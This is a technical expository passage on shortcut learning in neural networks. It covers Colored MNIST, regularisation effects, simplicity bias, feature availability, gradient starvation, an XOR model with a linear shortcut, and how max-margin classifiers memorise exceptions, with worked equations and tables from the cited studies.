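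The theorem does not cover incomplete supervision, where both the shortcut and the core feature predict every training label. Li's loss function then gives the two features the same weight, so when they indicate different labels, their contributions cancel and the classifier does no better than chance. The theorem also assumes only two inputs. A large network can memorise the training examples where the shortcut fails, so it may keep relying on the shortcut even when the core feature is perfect.

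### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset that fits Li's noisy case closely. They started from MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, and labelled the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and 5 to 9 as class 1. They flipped each label with probability 25%, so someone who read every digit correctly would still be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but used the wrong colour on a random 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. They wanted to test a penalty that uses the difference between the two training environments.

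Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so $\gamma = 2(0.75)-1 = 0.5$. Colour predicts it correctly 85% of the time on average in training and 10% of the time at test, so $\rho_{\text{train}}=0.7$ and $\rho_{\text{test}}=-0.8$. The dataset therefore meets the condition for adopting the shortcut and both conditions on the test data. The table shows how many of 10,000 images each feature would classify correctly.

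| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 6,375 | 750 |
| Only shape right | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Only colour right | 2,125 | 250 |
| Both wrong | 375 | 2,250 |

In Waterbirds, the label matches the bird whenever the bird and background disagree. Here, when colour and shape disagree in the training images, the label matches colour almost twice as often as shape. Predicting from colour gives an error of 15% in training and 90% at test, while predicting from shape gives 25% in both. Colour would also give the lower error on held-out images from the training environments.

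When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on these images with ERM, its accuracy was 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. The same kind of network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.5% on the training environments and 73.0% on the test environment.

The ERM network did not follow colour perfectly. Its test accuracy was 17.1%, above the 10% that colour alone would give. If it had followed either shape or colour whenever the two disagreed, it would have followed shape in about 11% of those cases. No rule that uses only shape and colour can average more than 85% in training, so the network had probably also memorised some individual images.

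Later experiments test this more broadly because they also trained on the environment where colour is usually wrong. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports ERM's accuracy when each of the three environments in turn is the test set. The predictions in the table assume that the network reads every digit correctly and that the two training environments are the same size.

| How often colour is right in the training environments | Average $\rho_{\text{train}}$ | How often colour is right at test | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
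|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | −0.1 | 90% | 75% | 71.7% |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 80% | 75% | 72.9% |
| 90% and 80% | 0.7 | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports corresponding figures of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. In the first two rows, the network could have used colour to score 90% or 80% at test if it had learned which label each colour usually went with there, but using colour would barely have lowered its training loss.

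These results agree with the threshold but don't test its exact position, because no training mix has a $\rho_{\text{train}}$ close to 0.5. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the strength of the colour link more finely. Shape predicted the label correctly about 85% of the time. Colour matched the label with a probability that ranged from 50% to 98% in training, and the link was reversed at test. ERM relied more on colour as this probability rose, and its test accuracy fell to 14% at the top of the range. A rule that used only colour would have scored 2%, so the model must still have followed shape on some examples. The switch in Li's model is sudden because its two inputs have only two values each. If a feature can provide strong or weak evidence, a classifier can follow shape when the digit is clear and colour when it is unclear.

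### Regularisation and the scale of the features

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study how much a model relies on a shortcut when the label depends on the core feature plus random noise. The shortcut correlates with the core feature, but adds no information about the label to someone who already knows the core feature. Their measure resembles a background swap. They keep an example's shortcut $s$, replace its core feature with a random, unrelated one $\tilde c$, and calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label $y$:

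$$\mathcal{C}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde c,s),\,y\big).$$

For example, $\mathcal{C}$ is positive if the model still leans towards "boat" after a truck has replaced the boat on a blue background, and zero if the model ignores the background.

Linear regression without a penalty gives the shortcut a weight of zero on average. Each learned weight equals the true weight, which is zero for the shortcut, plus an error that comes only from the noise. This error is small when there are far more examples than features.

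A ridge penalty changes this, and a case with one core feature and one shortcut shows why. Let the core feature have variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and let the shortcut have variance $v$ and correlation $\alpha$ with the core feature. With unlimited data, Bombari and Mondelli's general formula reduces to

$$\mathcal{C}=\frac{\lambda\alpha^2}{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/v)-\alpha^2}.$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, so is $\mathcal{C}$. As $\lambda$ grows, $\mathcal{C}$ first rises, because the penalty adds up squared weights and is therefore smaller when a signal is spread over two correlated features. Weights of 1 and 0 incur twice the penalty of weights of ½ and ½. With $\alpha=0.7$, $v=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the core feature's weight falls from 1 to 0.85 and the shortcut's rises from 0 to 0.10. If $\lambda$ becomes very large, $\mathcal{C}$ falls back towards zero, but only because all of the model's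 predictions do.

With the same $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, raising the shortcut's variance $v$ from 0.25 to 4 also raises $\mathcal{C}$ from 0.047 to 0.077, because a feature that varies more needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. Features with many dimensions behave similarly. Bombari and Mondelli's bound on $\mathcal{C}$ rises with the shortcut's variance in its most variable direction, and falls as more of the shortcut's variation becomes independent of the core feature. They interpret a few dominant directions as a sign of a simple pattern, such as a uniformly blue background. When they spread the variance of the backgrounds more evenly over all directions in 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks, the trained model relied on the backgrounds less.

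*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) proves that in ridge regression, shrinking the shortcut feature before fitting lowers the error on data where that feature is no longer linked to the label. The benefit vanishes as the penalty approaches zero, because the regression can then compensate by giving the smaller feature a larger weight.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that reliance on the shortcut trades off against test loss on unshifted data. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the test loss at first falls, because the penalty makes the weights less sensitive to noise in the labels. Meanwhile, $\mathcal{C}$ rises. The value of $\lambda$ that minimises the test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still increasing. Someone who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source would therefore choose a model that relies on the shortcut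 to some extent, though the proof doesn't show that this reliance must be large. The proof assumes that the components of the core feature are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that there are many more examples than input dimensions.

Leaving out the penalty does not always prevent a model from relying on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli found that two-layer networks relied on shortcuts even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they analysed a simpler network that has a fixed random first layer and trains only its output weights. When this network has many more weights than training examples, it behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if nobody added one. With 2,000 examples and 800 input dimensions, the common activation function tanh produced an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the network visibly relied on the shortcut. With a nearly linear activation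 function, the effective penalty was about 0.005 and the network relied on the shortcut almost not at all.

A penalty can also protect against shortcuts that arise by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) considers linear models trained on a network's internal activations. In a finite sample, a direction unrelated to the target will still correlate with it slightly. Regression without a penalty divides each direction's covariance with the target by the direction's variance, so a direction that barely varies can get a very large weight. A ridge penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor above a minimum. The right amount of regularisation therefore depends on whether the shortcut is a strong pattern in the data or a weak chance correlation in the sample.

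### When more data of the same kind help

In Li's noisy case, more data make the shortcut more certain. Suppose that ERM chooses between the shortcut rule and the core rule on $n$ independent training examples. If $\Delta=\rho_{\text{train}}-\gamma$ is positive, ERM chooses the shortcut with a probability of at least

$$1-e^{-n\Delta^2/8}.$$

In Colored MNIST, $\Delta$ is 0.2. The guaranteed probability is 39% with 100 images, 99.3% with 1,000 and practically 100% with 10,000. Shape might fit a small sample better by luck, but this is very unlikely in a large one.

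In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, more data do help. Their unpenalised regression gets closer to the true weights, and the effective penalty of their simplified network shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The settings differ in whether the shortcut still provides information about the label once the core feature is known. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colours after flipping the labels, so colour contains information about the flips that the digit doesn't. Had they coloured the images before the flips, with the same 85% agreement, colour would have matched the final label on only

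$$0.85\times0.75+0.15\times0.25=67.5\%$$

of the training images, and shape would have been the better predictor.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, tested a case of this second kind. They started with core features that separate the classes perfectly, then flipped some labels at random, which made the shortcut less accurate too. In their simulations, label noise raised the error on minority groups much more than on majority groups, but adding data lowered the error on all groups. Ahuja, in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, reaches a similar conclusion for data in which the core feature determines the label and the shortcut is correlated with the label only because of how people selected the examples. With enough samples, ERM finds the rule that works on shifted data.

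The pneumonia X-rays may combine the two situations. When a scan is ambiguous, knowing the hospital's disease rate helps predict the label beyond what the lungs show, and training on more scans from the same hospitals would not change that.

In Li's model, the training data have to change enough to bring $\rho_{\text{train}}$ below $\gamma$. For Colored MNIST, this would mean adding images whose colour is unrelated to the label until they made up more than 28.6% of the training set, since $0.7\times(1-0.286)\approx0.5$. Images from the test environment, where colour usually indicates the wrong label, would need to make up only about 13.4%.

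## Predicting which feature a network learns first

In Li's noisy case, a classifier adopts the shortcut because it predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. But networks also adopt shortcuts that predict the labels no better than the core feature does, or even worse. This happens because networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The network first learns features that lower the loss quickly, and it may then have little to gain from features that take longer to learn.

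### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with images that stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph of a vehicle. One class showed a zero above a car, and the other showed a one above a truck. This pairing held in all 50,000 training images, so a network could have used either the digit or the vehicle to tell the classes apart. The vehicles were learnable on their own, since GoogLeNet, a standard image network, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it saw only the photographs.

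After training four networks on the stacked images, the researchers randomised one half of each test image at a time. They first replaced each digit with one from a randomly chosen image and left the vehicle unchanged, then did the reverse. They report the results as the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to the AUC used for the skin-lesion audit. As with the AUC, a perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 because the classes are the same size.

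| Network | Digit randomised | Vehicle randomised |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks were 100% accurate on intact images. Randomising the digit reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicle had almost no effect on their accuracy or confidence.

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. If the feature is a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs only one piece, a cut at zero. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the number line, it needs six cuts. Networks trained on synthetic data with both kinds of feature used only the feature that needed the fewest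 cuts, even when the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

Nobody can count the cuts for a photograph of a truck, so the claim that the digit is simpler is a judgement. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such studies used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature, and proposes a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

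A small example shows why gradient descent favours the simple feature. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $x_1$ always equals $y$. The input $x_2$ is 0 when $y=-1$, and either $+1$ or $-1$ at random when $y=+1$. Either input determines the label, but their average products with the label differ:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y\,x_2]=0.$$

Early in training, the gradient for an input's weight depends largely on this average. The weights on $x_1$ therefore start growing at once, while the positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel out. Shah and colleagues add many inputs of pure noise to data of this kind and prove that a network with one hidden layer ends up relying on $x_1$. With $d$ inputs in total, the weights on $x_1$ are larger than those on $x_2$ by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

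A network can also learn a simple feature instead of a more predictive complex one. In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% on test data, but those trained with it reached only 94% to 95%, and randomising it reduced their accuracy to about 50%. The researchers had searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay for the most accurate networks, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the result.

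This is consistent with Li's theorem, in which a perfect core feature decides every prediction, because Li's classifier receives that feature as a ready-made input and only has to weight it, whereas these networks had to construct the seven-band feature first. They also scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong.

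Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because each had learned the same simple feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can hurt a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if that group's examples are more complex for the model.

### Predictivity and availability

Counting cuts covers only one way a feature can be easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use a broader term, availability, for how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. They contrast it with predictivity, or how reliably the feature indicates the label, and they designed a dataset to vary the two separately.

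Each example has a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. Given the label $y$, the values follow normal distributions with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$ and a variance of 1. The sign of each value is a guess at the label, and the guess is right with probability

$$\rho_i=\Phi(\mu_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, which requires $\mu_c=1.28$. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has $\mu_s=1.04$. Within each class, the two values had a correlation of 0.6.

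The network never sees these values directly. It sees a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length one. The amplification factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability. With $\alpha_s/\alpha_c=64$, the shortcut's contribution is scaled up 64 times relative to the core feature's, but it reveals no more about the label. A classifier could undo the scaling by giving the shortcut a weight 64 times smaller.

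Even an ideal classifier would use this shortcut a little, because it provides some information that the core feature lacks. With these settings, the best rule takes the sign of

$$(\mu_s-0.6\mu_c)\,z_s+(\mu_c-0.6\mu_s)\,z_c\approx 0.27\,z_s+0.66\,z_c.$$

It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the best rule does. They record the answers at $n=900$ points spread evenly over the possible values of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and calculate

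$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

with the answer $\hat y_i$ coded as 1 for one class and 0 for the other. A model that uses only the shortcut scores $+1$, and one that uses only the core feature scores $-1$. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best rule.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature; in one example, the network's bias was 0.53. At an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the bias increased with the number of layers.

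In a separate test, the researchers compared activation functions, which determine how each unit transforms its input, at a ratio of 32 and with both features at 0.9. Networks with linear units had a smaller bias towards the shortcut than those with tanh units or ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The researchers also made the core feature less available without changing its size, by passing it through random nonlinear layers before feeding it to the network. This again increased the bias.

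Hermann and colleagues tested whether the same happens in images by drawing a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut and the square's colour encoded the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and varied the circle's availability by changing how many pixels it covered. When the two features were equally predictive, a larger circle produced a larger shortcut bias. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even if it was less predictive. They suggest that this may be why models use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

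Hermann and colleagues found signs of the same effect in Waterbirds. They trained ResNet-18 on images where the bird matched the label 99% of the time and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the background and bird disagreed fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. They conclude that the background is more available than the bird. But the optimal classifier in this comparison identifies both features perfectly. A network trained on 1,200 images may recognise birds poorly, which would make the bird a weaker predictor for that network than the 99% figure suggests.

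Direct edits to the images provide better evidence. The networks classified more birds correctly on the conflicting images after the researchers enlarged the birds, deleted patches of the background or converted the background to greyscale. Someone who knows the shortcut and can separate it from the object could use such edits in training, without collecting new labels. But deleting patches may also make it harder to tell land from water, which could lower the background's predictivity as well as its availability.

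### The kernel analysis

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for why nonlinear networks respond to availability. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. Such a network behaves like a regression on a fixed set of functions determined by its architecture and the data. In their setting, a linear network's prediction depends on only one of these functions, while a ReLU network's depends on two.

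They then rescale one feature's availability in the formula for the prediction and compare the new prediction with the original, ignoring any change in overall size. In the linear network, rescaling only multiplies its single function by a constant, so the comparison never shows a difference between the features. This is compatible with Bombari and Mondelli's finding that a shortcut's variance matters in ridge regression, because the kernel analysis leaves out ridge regression's penalty on the weights.

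In the ReLU network, rescaling can change the balance between the two functions. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the features' availabilities, and $|\zeta_1|$ and $|\zeta_2|$ measure how sensitive the prediction is to each, then

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\big).$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and $\mu$. If the features are equally predictive, that is the more available one. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once its availability is more than $1.28/1.04\approx1.24$ times the core feature's. The experiments used a ratio of 64, far above this threshold.

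The formula predicts the direction of the bias but not its strength in a trained network. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of the comparison. To reach a solution, the researchers also assumed that the values vary little within each class and replaced the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, so the theorem strictly applies only to the approximate kernel. Their experiments did not need these assumptions, so they are stronger evidence than the theorem that availability affects ordinary networks.

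### Gradient starvation

Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on squared error, but most classifiers use cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. With this loss, a feature that the network learns early can directly slow the learning of others. An example's effect on any weight $w$ is

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log(1+e^{-m})=\sigma(-m)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial w},\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

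The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows:

| Margin | Weight of the example in the gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

The factor doesn't depend on which feature produced the margin. If the background alone gives a waterbird a margin of 4, that image contributes about 1/28 as much to learning about birds as it did at the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" in an analysis where frequent features slowed the learning of rare ones.

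The minority examples limit the effect. Suppose that a network has learned only the shortcut, with weight $w$, and that a share $q$ of the examples contradict it. The majority examples have a margin of $w$ and the minority examples have a margin of $-w$. Their pushes on the shortcut's weight cancel when

$$(1-q)\,\sigma(-w)=q\,\sigma(w),\quad\text{so}\quad w=\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

When the shortcut stops growing, the total push towards a core feature that is always right is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of examples in the minority. With $q=5\%$, as in Waterbirds, this happens at a margin of 2.9. The push towards the core feature has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, and half of what remains comes from the minority examples. If supervision is incomplete, $q$ is zero, so the shortcut's margin keeps growing and the push towards the core feature falls towards zero.

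Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a formal theory. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a wide network with two features of unequal strength that share some examples. Their analysis uses cross-entropy with a ridge penalty and the same kind of kernel approximation as Hermann and colleagues' theory. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability, so we cannot tell which of the two causes the starvation.

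Starvation can set in abruptly. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate alone and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curve.

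Starvation can also improve generalisation if the dominant feature stays reliable in use, because the network never learns weaker features that would lead to overfitting.

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replace the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs, which they call spectral decoupling:

$$\sum_i \log(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2.$$

A network can lower its loss on an example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning another one. Relying more on the old feature also enlarges the outputs for every other example that has it, which increases the penalty. The table shows the results on two datasets described earlier.

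| | Ordinary training | With the output penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, training accuracy | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 40.4% | 83.2% |

On Colored MNIST, the network learned colour despite the penalty. On images with the colours but no digits, the networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, because they followed the misleading colours. The network with the penalty made less confident predictions from colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

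The Colored MNIST result is weak evidence that the method would work when the shift is unknown. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so the training data gave no reason to prefer a network with 70.0% training accuracy over one that used colour. The researchers used the test environment to tune every method they compared. They acknowledge that this is not possible in general and present the result only as a sign that the penalty can control which features a network learns.

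The CelebA result is closer to a practical problem, since the training data include some blond men, who contradict the shortcut. The penalised network's training loss used no group labels, yet its score on the worst group came within five points of the 87.8% achieved by Sagawa and colleagues' method, which was built around those labels. For this task, however, the penalty pulled the outputs towards a chosen target instead of zero, and its strength and target were tuned separately for each class, for a total of four values.

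An output penalty also can't resolve incomplete supervision by itself, because it depends only on the network's outputs, and a rule based on the bird can give the same outputs as one based on the background. The penalty might still change which rule the network learns.

### An XOR label with a linear shortcut

The theories of availability and starvation above treat the network as nearly fixed during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a network that learns its own features, from the first training step until the shortcut determines almost all of its predictions.

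Each example in their model consists of $d$ inputs, all equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

$$y=-x_1x_2,$$

so it is $+1$ when the first two inputs differ and $-1$ when they are the same. This is the "exclusive or" function, or XOR. The third input, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a minority share $q$ of the examples. The remaining inputs are random noise. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ reveals anything about the label alone, so the core feature lacks the direct correlation that would give it a fast start.

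A network could still learn the label perfectly, because

$$y=\tfrac12\big(|x_1-x_2|-|x_1+x_2|\big),$$

and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network has $p$ such units in one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x).$$

They train both the input weights $w_j$ and the output weights $a_j$ on the logistic loss, using a new batch at every step. For each unit, they track $w_{\text{sp}}$, its weight on the shortcut, and $w_{\text{sig}}$, the part of its input weights that helps compute XOR.

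**Phase Ia** is very short. A unit helps the network follow the shortcut only if its output weight and its weight on $x_3$ have the same sign. Some units start with mismatched signs, and gradient descent corrects them within about $\sqrt{\log d}/(\eta\sqrt d)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

In **Phase Ib**, the shortcut's weight grows exponentially. Each step increases it by roughly

$$\eta\,(|w_{\text{sp}}|+\theta),$$

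where $\theta$ is the size of the initial weights. The XOR component also grows in proportion to its own size, but the extra term that gets it started is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, $\sqrt d$ is 100. The shortcut does not yet suppress XOR learning at this stage, but it has a much larger head start. After about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps, the network's answer is almost always the value of $x_3$.

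**Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about $\bar\gamma$ and minority examples have a margin of about $-\bar\gamma$, where $\bar\gamma$ is roughly the average squared weight on the shortcut. Each step changes that weight by about

$$\eta\,w_{\text{sp}}\big(1-q-\sigma(\bar\gamma)\big).$$

As $\bar\gamma$ rises, $\sigma(\bar\gamma)$ approaches 1 and the shortcut grows more slowly. The growth of the XOR component is also multiplied by a factor of $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, because nearly all the examples are in the majority and their weight in the gradient is close to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ once the margin is large. The shortcut therefore suppresses XOR learning more strongly as training continues, which is another case of gradient starvation.

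The theorem gives the accuracy at the end of this phase. With high probability,

$$\text{majority accuracy}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{minority accuracy}\le d^{-C}$$

for a large constant $C$. As the number of inputs grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0. An earlier analysis had shown that the same kind of network can learn XOR from about $d$ examples, times a power of $\log d$, when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this many examples is not enough once the shortcut is present.

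The proof requires the minority share to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. Phase I also works with a constant share, but Phase II does not, because the minority examples would eventually stop the shortcut from growing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fixed share such as the 5% in Waterbirds. It also describes the network after a particular number of steps, so it doesn't establish what longer training would do. Each batch contains new examples, so the network can't memorise exceptions as it could if it saw the same 56 waterbirds on land many times.

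For a constant minority share, the evidence is preliminary but more encouraging. The shortcut's margin reaches a balance at $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, the same value as in the gradient starvation calculation. If the margin overshoots this value, the shortcut's weight starts to shrink and suppresses XOR less. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority share, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units specialised in XOR and others in the shortcut, so the network retained both features. This matters for methods that depend on a network containing the core feature even when it mostly relies on something else.

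LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a single idealised unit that starts with the shortcut at its balance point, where $\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. If the XOR component starts at size $s_0$, it catches up with the shortcut after a training time of

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0)}{2q(1-q)\,\gamma^*}.$$

Dividing $\tau^*$ by the learning rate gives the number of steps. The table uses a starting size of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05.

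| Minority share | Shortcut's margin at balance | Steps until XOR catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 253 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 368 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1,180 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 8,075 |

For this unit, reducing the minority share from 5% to 0.1% makes the wait about 22 times longer, so a training run that is long enough for one dataset could end too early for another. The exact step counts would not carry over to a real network, because the formula omits how the growing XOR component affects the margins and how units influence each other. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not give a proof for a whole network, and they expect one to require new techniques.

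## Why the shortcut remains after the training loss reaches zero

Longer training often fails to remove a shortcut that the model learned first, even when the core feature fits every training label and the shortcut fails on a few. A classifier that uses only the core feature can then bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. But many other classifiers also fit all the labels, and the one that gradient descent approaches may still rely on the shortcut.

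### The classifier that training approaches

A linear classifier with weights $w$ has margin $m_i=y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$ on example $i$. The data are linearly separable if some choice of weights makes every margin positive. Doubling such weights doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss further, so the loss never quite reaches zero. The weights therefore keep growing during training, while their direction converges.

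Once the margins are large, an example's loss is close to $e^{-m}$. An example with a margin of 10 then contributes about 150 times as much loss as one with a margin of 15, so further training mostly raises the smallest margins. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, start from a known consequence of this. The direction of the weights tends to that of the max-margin classifier, which solves

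$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example.}$$

The squared norm $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Training ends up at the classifier with the smallest squared norm among those that give every example a margin of at least 1.

With only two inputs, the cheapest classifier ignores the shortcut. Let the core input equal the label and let the shortcut input be $+B$ or $-B$. The majority and minority examples require

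$$w_c+Bw_s\ge1\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_c-Bw_s\ge1.$$

Adding the two gives $w_c\ge1$, so the best choice is $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) make this observation in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and call the result a paradox, because the four combinations of label and shortcut seem to capture everything important about cows, camels and their backgrounds. The result holds as long as there is at least one exception, however rare exceptions are. It is also consistent with Li's two-input theorem, in which a perfect core feature decides every prediction.

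### Memorising the exceptions

Puli and colleagues made the failure reappear by adding inputs that contain only random noise. Each example in their data has a core input equal to the label, a shortcut input of $\pm B$, and many independent noise inputs with a variance of 1. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each and $B=10$. The shortcut agreed with the label on 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples.

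After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier had a training loss of about $10^{-9}$ and got every training label right, but it still got less than 40% of the test labels right. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it didn't. The classifier had used noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label, and that noise doesn't help it classify new examples of this kind.

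An example with fewer exceptions shows why this can require only a small norm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training examples are exceptions, with 3,000 noise inputs and the same $B=10$. The core rule gives every example a margin of exactly 1 and has a squared norm of 1.

The alternative starts with a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut. This gives majority examples a margin of 1 and costs only $0.1^2=0.01$, because the shortcut's large scale does most of the work. The exceptions now have a margin of $-1$, and the noise has to add 2 to each. The classifier can do this with noise weights of

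$$w_{\text{noise}}=\frac{2}{3{,}000}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{exceptions}} y_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the list of noise values for example $i$. The squared length of each $\delta_i$ is about 3,000, so each exception gains about 2. Two random lists this long are nearly perpendicular, so fitting one exception barely changes the score of any other example. The total cost is

$$0.01+4\times\frac{10}{3{,}000}\approx0.023.$$

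This sum omits the interference that arises because the vectors are only nearly perpendicular. The noise weights shift a typical majority example's margin by about 0.12 in either direction, and the most affected of the 9,990 examples by several times that. Larger weights can compensate for this, which raises the total to roughly 0.06.

The alternatives to the shortcut also include classifiers that combine the core feature with some noise. Puli and colleagues cover these by proving that, for $n$ examples and $d$ noise inputs, any classifier that relies on the core feature at least as much as the shortcut has a squared norm of at least about $1/(4+d/n)$.

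| Classifier | Squared norm |
|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 1 |
| Any mixture that relies at least as much on the core feature | 0.23 or more |
| Shortcut plus memorised exceptions | about 0.06 |

The max-margin classifier must therefore rely more on the shortcut. More training would only bring the weights closer to it.

Puli and colleagues prove more generally that when exceptions are rare, there are many noise inputs and the shortcut's scale is large enough, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and its accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%. But the proof requires more than 5 million times as many inputs as exceptions, so it doesn't cover their own experiment. Constants like this are usually much larger than necessary, and the example with 10 exceptions suggests that this one is too.

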